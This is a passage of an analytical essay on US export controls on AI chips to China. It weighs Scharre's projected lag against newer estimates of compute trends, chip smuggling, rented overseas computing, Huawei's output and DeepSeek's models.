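The algorithmic trend Scharre used covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Developers now put much more compute into later stages, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages and used a smaller model.

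Serving users takes compute as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between development and serving users in 2025. The company's total capacity grew 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million.

A restricted developer pays the cost penalty on all of this work. Algorithms invented elsewhere make it cheaper to repeat an old training run, but the developer still needs chips to test its own ideas and serve its users. A ban could therefore hold back a country's research and its everyday use of AI even if its best model were only two years behind.

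### Do algorithms spread freely?

Scharre's projected delay of two to three years assumes that the restricted developer gets new algorithms as soon as anyone else has them. He warns that this access may not last, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun to withhold details of their best models. If publicly available algorithms improved half as fast, the delay for a 2026 model would double to four years.

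Even American companies don't seem to share everything. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer reports that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs had made.

Copying also saves less compute than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so even with borrowed ideas they have had to work out what works. Developers with plenty of compute can copy too, especially when their rivals publish their models.

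Some algorithmic gains may depend on having a lot of compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer with fewer chips would then gain less from the same idea, and the delay would be longer than the formula gives. But these experiments were tiny by modern standards, and it is uncertain whether the pattern continues at the scale of a frontier model.

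A restricted developer can also shorten the delay by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and so benefit from work done on better chips. It may not need to train a model at all if it can download one. Scharre noted that developers released a free equivalent of GPT-3 after 14 months and of GPT-3.5 after seven. He thought Chinese access to such models was "negating the effectiveness" of the chip controls, and recommended that the government consider export controls on some trained models too.

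### Scharre's trends beside newer estimates

Epoch AI has since revised all the trends behind the projection. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the newer figures for compute, chips and costs. The newer figure for algorithms is the best guess of Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch. Scharre took his figure for algorithms from an earlier paper by Ho and colleagues.

| Trend | Scharre, 2024 | Newer estimate, 2026 |
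|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.3 times a year | 5 times a year |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.4 times a year | 1.5 times a year |
| Training cost | 2.4 times a year | 3.5 times a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.7 times a year | 10 times a year (80 percent range: 2 to 50) |

Although compute has grown faster than Scharre assumed, the largest known training runs have been somewhat smaller than he projected. He expected a model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2024. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above that threshold. Part of the difference arises because Scharre dates models by the end of training and Epoch dates them by release. His trend also implies a run of about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, but the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶.

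The likely reason is that his projection starts from GPT-4, which used about ten times as much compute as was typical for large models of its time. Even a faster trend could take a while to catch up with that projection.

Scharre's trend gives 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2026. Developers no longer publish such numbers, but the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a leading model of that year. If that is right, he was off by less than a factor of two.

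His cost projections are harder to check. He projected $650 million for a frontier run in 2025, but according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's comments suggest that it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, for a few tens of millions. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to figures Epoch AI has collected. The cost of one run has become a poor guide to what a developer must spend to stay at the frontier. There is no public figure to compare with his $1.5 billion projection for 2026.

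The newer rates change the penalty only slightly, to about 9 times in 2026 instead of 7 with faster chip progress from 2023 on, but they change the delay much more. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, better algorithms would cancel a ninefold penalty in just under a year, though within his range it could take anywhere from seven months to more than three years.

Ho stresses that the evidence is weak. Most estimates rest on a small number of models, and much of the measured progress may come from better training data, which a rival has to produce or buy. Others also think that Scharre's rate was too low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a much higher rate among developers who are catching up. One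 reply calls that an overestimate but agrees that threefold is too low. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 model in only months, which also fits better with a delay of a year or less.

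## The observed record: smuggling, rented computing and Chinese progress

Scharre's projection assumes a ban that works perfectly, which he never expected. In his 2024 report, he named smuggling, cloud computing and corporate restructuring as ways around the controls, and said the controls would not last forever. He wrote that limits on access to compute would probably "slow, but not halt" the spread of AI capabilities.

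In a Deutsche Welle interview excerpted by CNAS, Scharre said that denying China chips would keep it from building the most advanced systems, and that the gap would probably widen as chips improved. He also warned that anyone with access to a trained model doesn't need the advanced chips, which could make the controls ineffective. However, such access reduces the need for chips to train a model more than the need for chips to serve it to users.

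Scharre appears to have said little in public since then about smuggling, DeepSeek or Huawei's chips. CNAS posted the podcast on the AI diffusion rule on January 16, 2025, four days before DeepSeek released its R1 model. The evidence to test his expectations therefore comes from other people, including Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote CNAS's reports on smuggling.

### Estimates of smuggling

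Researchers can estimate smuggling by looking for chips that have gone missing from legitimate supply chains or for banned chips on sale in China.

According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), CNAS's October 2023 report suggested that smuggling was still fairly limited but would grow. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen of CSIS said he had found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. Industry sources told him that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024.

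For their June 2025 paper, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for listings of separate cards. CNAS (2025) puts the implied total at around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but describes the data as patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and several brokers can advertise the same chips.

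The two researchers fed this and other public evidence into a probabilistic model. According to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (2025), the model gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. Chinese buyers legally received roughly a million Nvidia chips that year, though mostly weaker ones. Smuggling could therefore have been anything from a minor to a major source of supply.

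Epoch AI's report of April 2026 works from both ends. It counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power.

- **Missing chips.** Epoch AI added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then made a deduction for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody had detected. Its middle assumption was that about a quarter had come to light. This gave 530,000.
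- **Chips on sale.** Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by their likely sales, which ranged from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year each. It then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave 700,000.

Combining the two produced a median of 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
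|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 chips | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS. Nobody has measured the share of smuggling that comes to light, so Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true share is 10 percent, the total is several times larger than if it is 80 percent.

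Customs records offer a more independent check. An analysis from September 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Smuggling would explain the difference. But customs totals don't show which servers held banned chips, and two countries can record the same shipment differently if it passes through a third.

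C4ADS (2026), a study by a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found far smaller numbers in individual records. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Another 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At the price the universities paid, about $30,000 a chip, the two groups total only about 500 chips. C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly an undercount, because they include only chips named in the documents. The records are better evidence of who gets the chips than of how many reach China. Most of the universities and institutes had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry.

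### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In one, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged several people connected with Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. The servers allegedly went to a front company that sent them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors specify only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but allege that brokers diverted most of the servers there. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

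Inspections are a weak defense against such schemes. Allen cites an investigation by the technology publication The Information, which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection.

The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so may have gone to China, though no court has established that.

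Megaspeed is also an example of the corporate restructuring that Scharre mentioned. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Three weeks later a newly formed Singaporean company took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. Chris McGuire describes this sequence in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, but with the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer, it raised enough to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers didn't need a license to sell to Megaspeed because it was Singaporean on paper.

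Commerce Department guidance of May 31, 2026, confirmed that the license requirement covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to the legal note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The guidance doesn't help if an exporter can't tell who owns the customer. The department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organizations on the Entity List on November 23, after months of reported delay, according to Rhodium Group.

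Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned that month over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive and then returned. On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he probably became aware around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some Nvidia chips into China. He said he hadn't known that Megaspeed was diverting any. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received, but he gave no figure, so his testimony doesn't narrow Epoch AI's range.

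### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can use banned chips without importing them. It can send its data and code to a data center in a country such as Malaysia, train a model there over the internet, and download the finished model to China. This is close to the danger Scharre described to Deutsche Welle.

Renting computing power was legal for most Chinese customers until November 2026, even when the data center was in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years. At least eleven Chinese organizations with links to the state had sought restricted technology through foreign cloud services. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates do not include rented computing power.

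The Commerce Department issued a rule restricting the practice on November 16, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center if the supplier knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after receiving the chips.

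Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million on the government's measure of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. The A100s that reportedly trained GPT-4 would exceed it about tenfold. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster into smaller ones on paper. A customer could still rent from several unconnected centers, but training one large model that way would be hard.

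The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Tang (2026) notes in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centers serving Chinese companies will have to identify their end users.

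Under the rule, officials will review applications for data centers case by case, and computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, needs no license. Someone will have to check that customers don't use the same chips for other purposes. Data centers that already served Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license, so it is too early to measure the rule's effect.

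Much depends on enforcement. In Rhodium Group's strict-controls scenario, the United States has 12 times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027, instead of 6 times. Unless the American total changes much, Chinese companies would have about half as much computing power as they otherwise would.

Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, argues that sweeping restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors, and favors targeted enforcement instead. The Megaspeed case partly supports this view, because better checks on one company's owners might have stopped billions of dollars' worth of sales. But such checks would not have stopped the legal renting of computing power.

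### How much computing power China can make

Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies on the Chinese foundry SMIC to make them. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it makes chips at the 7-nanometer generation with older deep ultraviolet machines, exposing some layers several times to print features too fine for a single exposure. Each extra step adds cost and another chance of a defect. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban exports to China of the immersion lithography machines this method needs.

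Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, a fifth the number of Nvidia chips China legally imported, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Huawei's 2026 production is equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or about 1 to 2 percent of the US figure of 6.9 million. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released in 2026, still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking hundreds of them into one system that can match an Nvidia system, but this takes more chips, which Huawei is short of.

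Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million. These totals are approximate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they compare chips only by peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. They don't account for memory or the links between chips.

On hardware, then, the record supports Scharre's expectation that China would fall well behind. Chinese models have done much better than Chinese chips.

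### DeepSeek

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a model at the level of GPT-4, for only $5.6 million. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the low cost helped start a debate over whether the chip controls worked. DeepSeek calculated the figure from the roughly 2.8 million hours of computing it had used on H800 chips, priced at a rental rate of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

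Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until late 2023, so training DeepSeek's V3 on it did not require smuggling. The model is therefore evidence about the loophole in the original rules.

DeepSeek's cost fits Scharre's trends, though it surprised many people. At his rate of algorithmic progress, matching GPT-4's $50 million training run on the same generation of chips would cost $4 million to $7 million after two to two and a half years. DeepSeek's figure falls in the middle of that range. The match is partly luck, since Epoch AI and DeepSeek calculated costs differently, but his projection does imply that a model as capable as GPT-4 would be cheap to train by the end of 2024.

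Training that takes little compute also creates a problem for the new rule on renting. A company that stayed just under the limit, with about 760 H100s, could repeat V3's final training run in five months. The same company would need well over a century for a frontier run on the scale Scharre projected for 2026.

DeepSeek's next model, R1, was harder to reconcile with his forecast. Released on January 20, 2025, it works through a problem in steps before answering, an approach OpenAI had introduced with o1 in September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged the two models roughly equal and noted that DeepSeek had an early version of R1 within a couple of months of o1's release. Chinese companies had taken much longer to catch up in earlier years.

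Some saw R1 as proof that the controls had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the chip shortage pushed Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently, so the controls may have sped up China's progress. The Carnegie Endowment also attributes DeepSeek's efficiency partly to the controls. That is plausible, but V3 cost about what the existing trend implied, so it is hard to credit the shortage with an exceptional leap. American companies can also use the methods DeepSeek published, and they have more chips to use them on.

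RAND rejects the conclusion that Washington should lift the controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* explains that a new generation of chips takes two or three years to develop and deliver, so the controls had not yet taken full effect. Chinese companies could get by with older chips for a while by paying more and optimizing their software. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem had never been money and that the bans on advanced chips were the problem. His complaint is good evidence that the controls hurt, though it doesn't show how much.

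### Why Chinese models are closer than Scharre projected

In January 2026 Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Scharre projected a gap of two to three years.

The two numbers measure different things. Scharre's delay applies to frontier models from 2026 to 2029 and to a developer whose chips never improve after 2020. For a 2025 frontier model, the formula behind his projection gives a delay of 20 months. DeepSeek also had better chips than he assumed, because the H800 calculates as fast as the H100, a 2022 chip. The table applies the formula to developers with chips of different ages, using both his rate of algorithmic progress and the faster rate that Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers most likely.

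| Best chips available | Delay if algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year | Delay if they improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 level | 20 months | 9 months |
| 2022 level | 12 months | 5 months |
| 2024 level | 4 months | 2 months |

A seven-month lag is compatible with several of these combinations. If Scharre was right about algorithms, Chinese developers must have had chips from between 2022 and 2024, which they could have smuggled or rented. If Ho is right, chips from between 2020 and 2022 would have been enough, and the lag is not evidence of leaks. Epoch AI's smuggling figures make it likely that leaks contributed, but nobody knows how many of the smuggled chips went to the companies with the best models.

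Copying would shorten the lag further. A model distilled from a stronger one may score well on common tests but do worse on unfamiliar work, in which case the measured lag understates the real one. Copying also includes adopting an approach that a rival has shown to work. DeepSeek knew to try training models to reason once OpenAI had done it successfully.

The forecast may also have been wrong for a more basic reason. Scharre's trends leave out reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the improvement in reasoning models like R1. Developers were not yet using much compute for it in 2024, so a company with fewer chips could catch up. The advantage of having more chips should grow as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning.

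The remote access rule could help show which of these explanations is right. If Chinese developers have kept up mainly by using foreign chips, strict enforcement should lengthen their lag over the next few years. If they lose those chips and stay about seven months behind, better algorithms and copying are the more likely reasons. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, expects controls to delay China but not to secure a lasting American lead, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.
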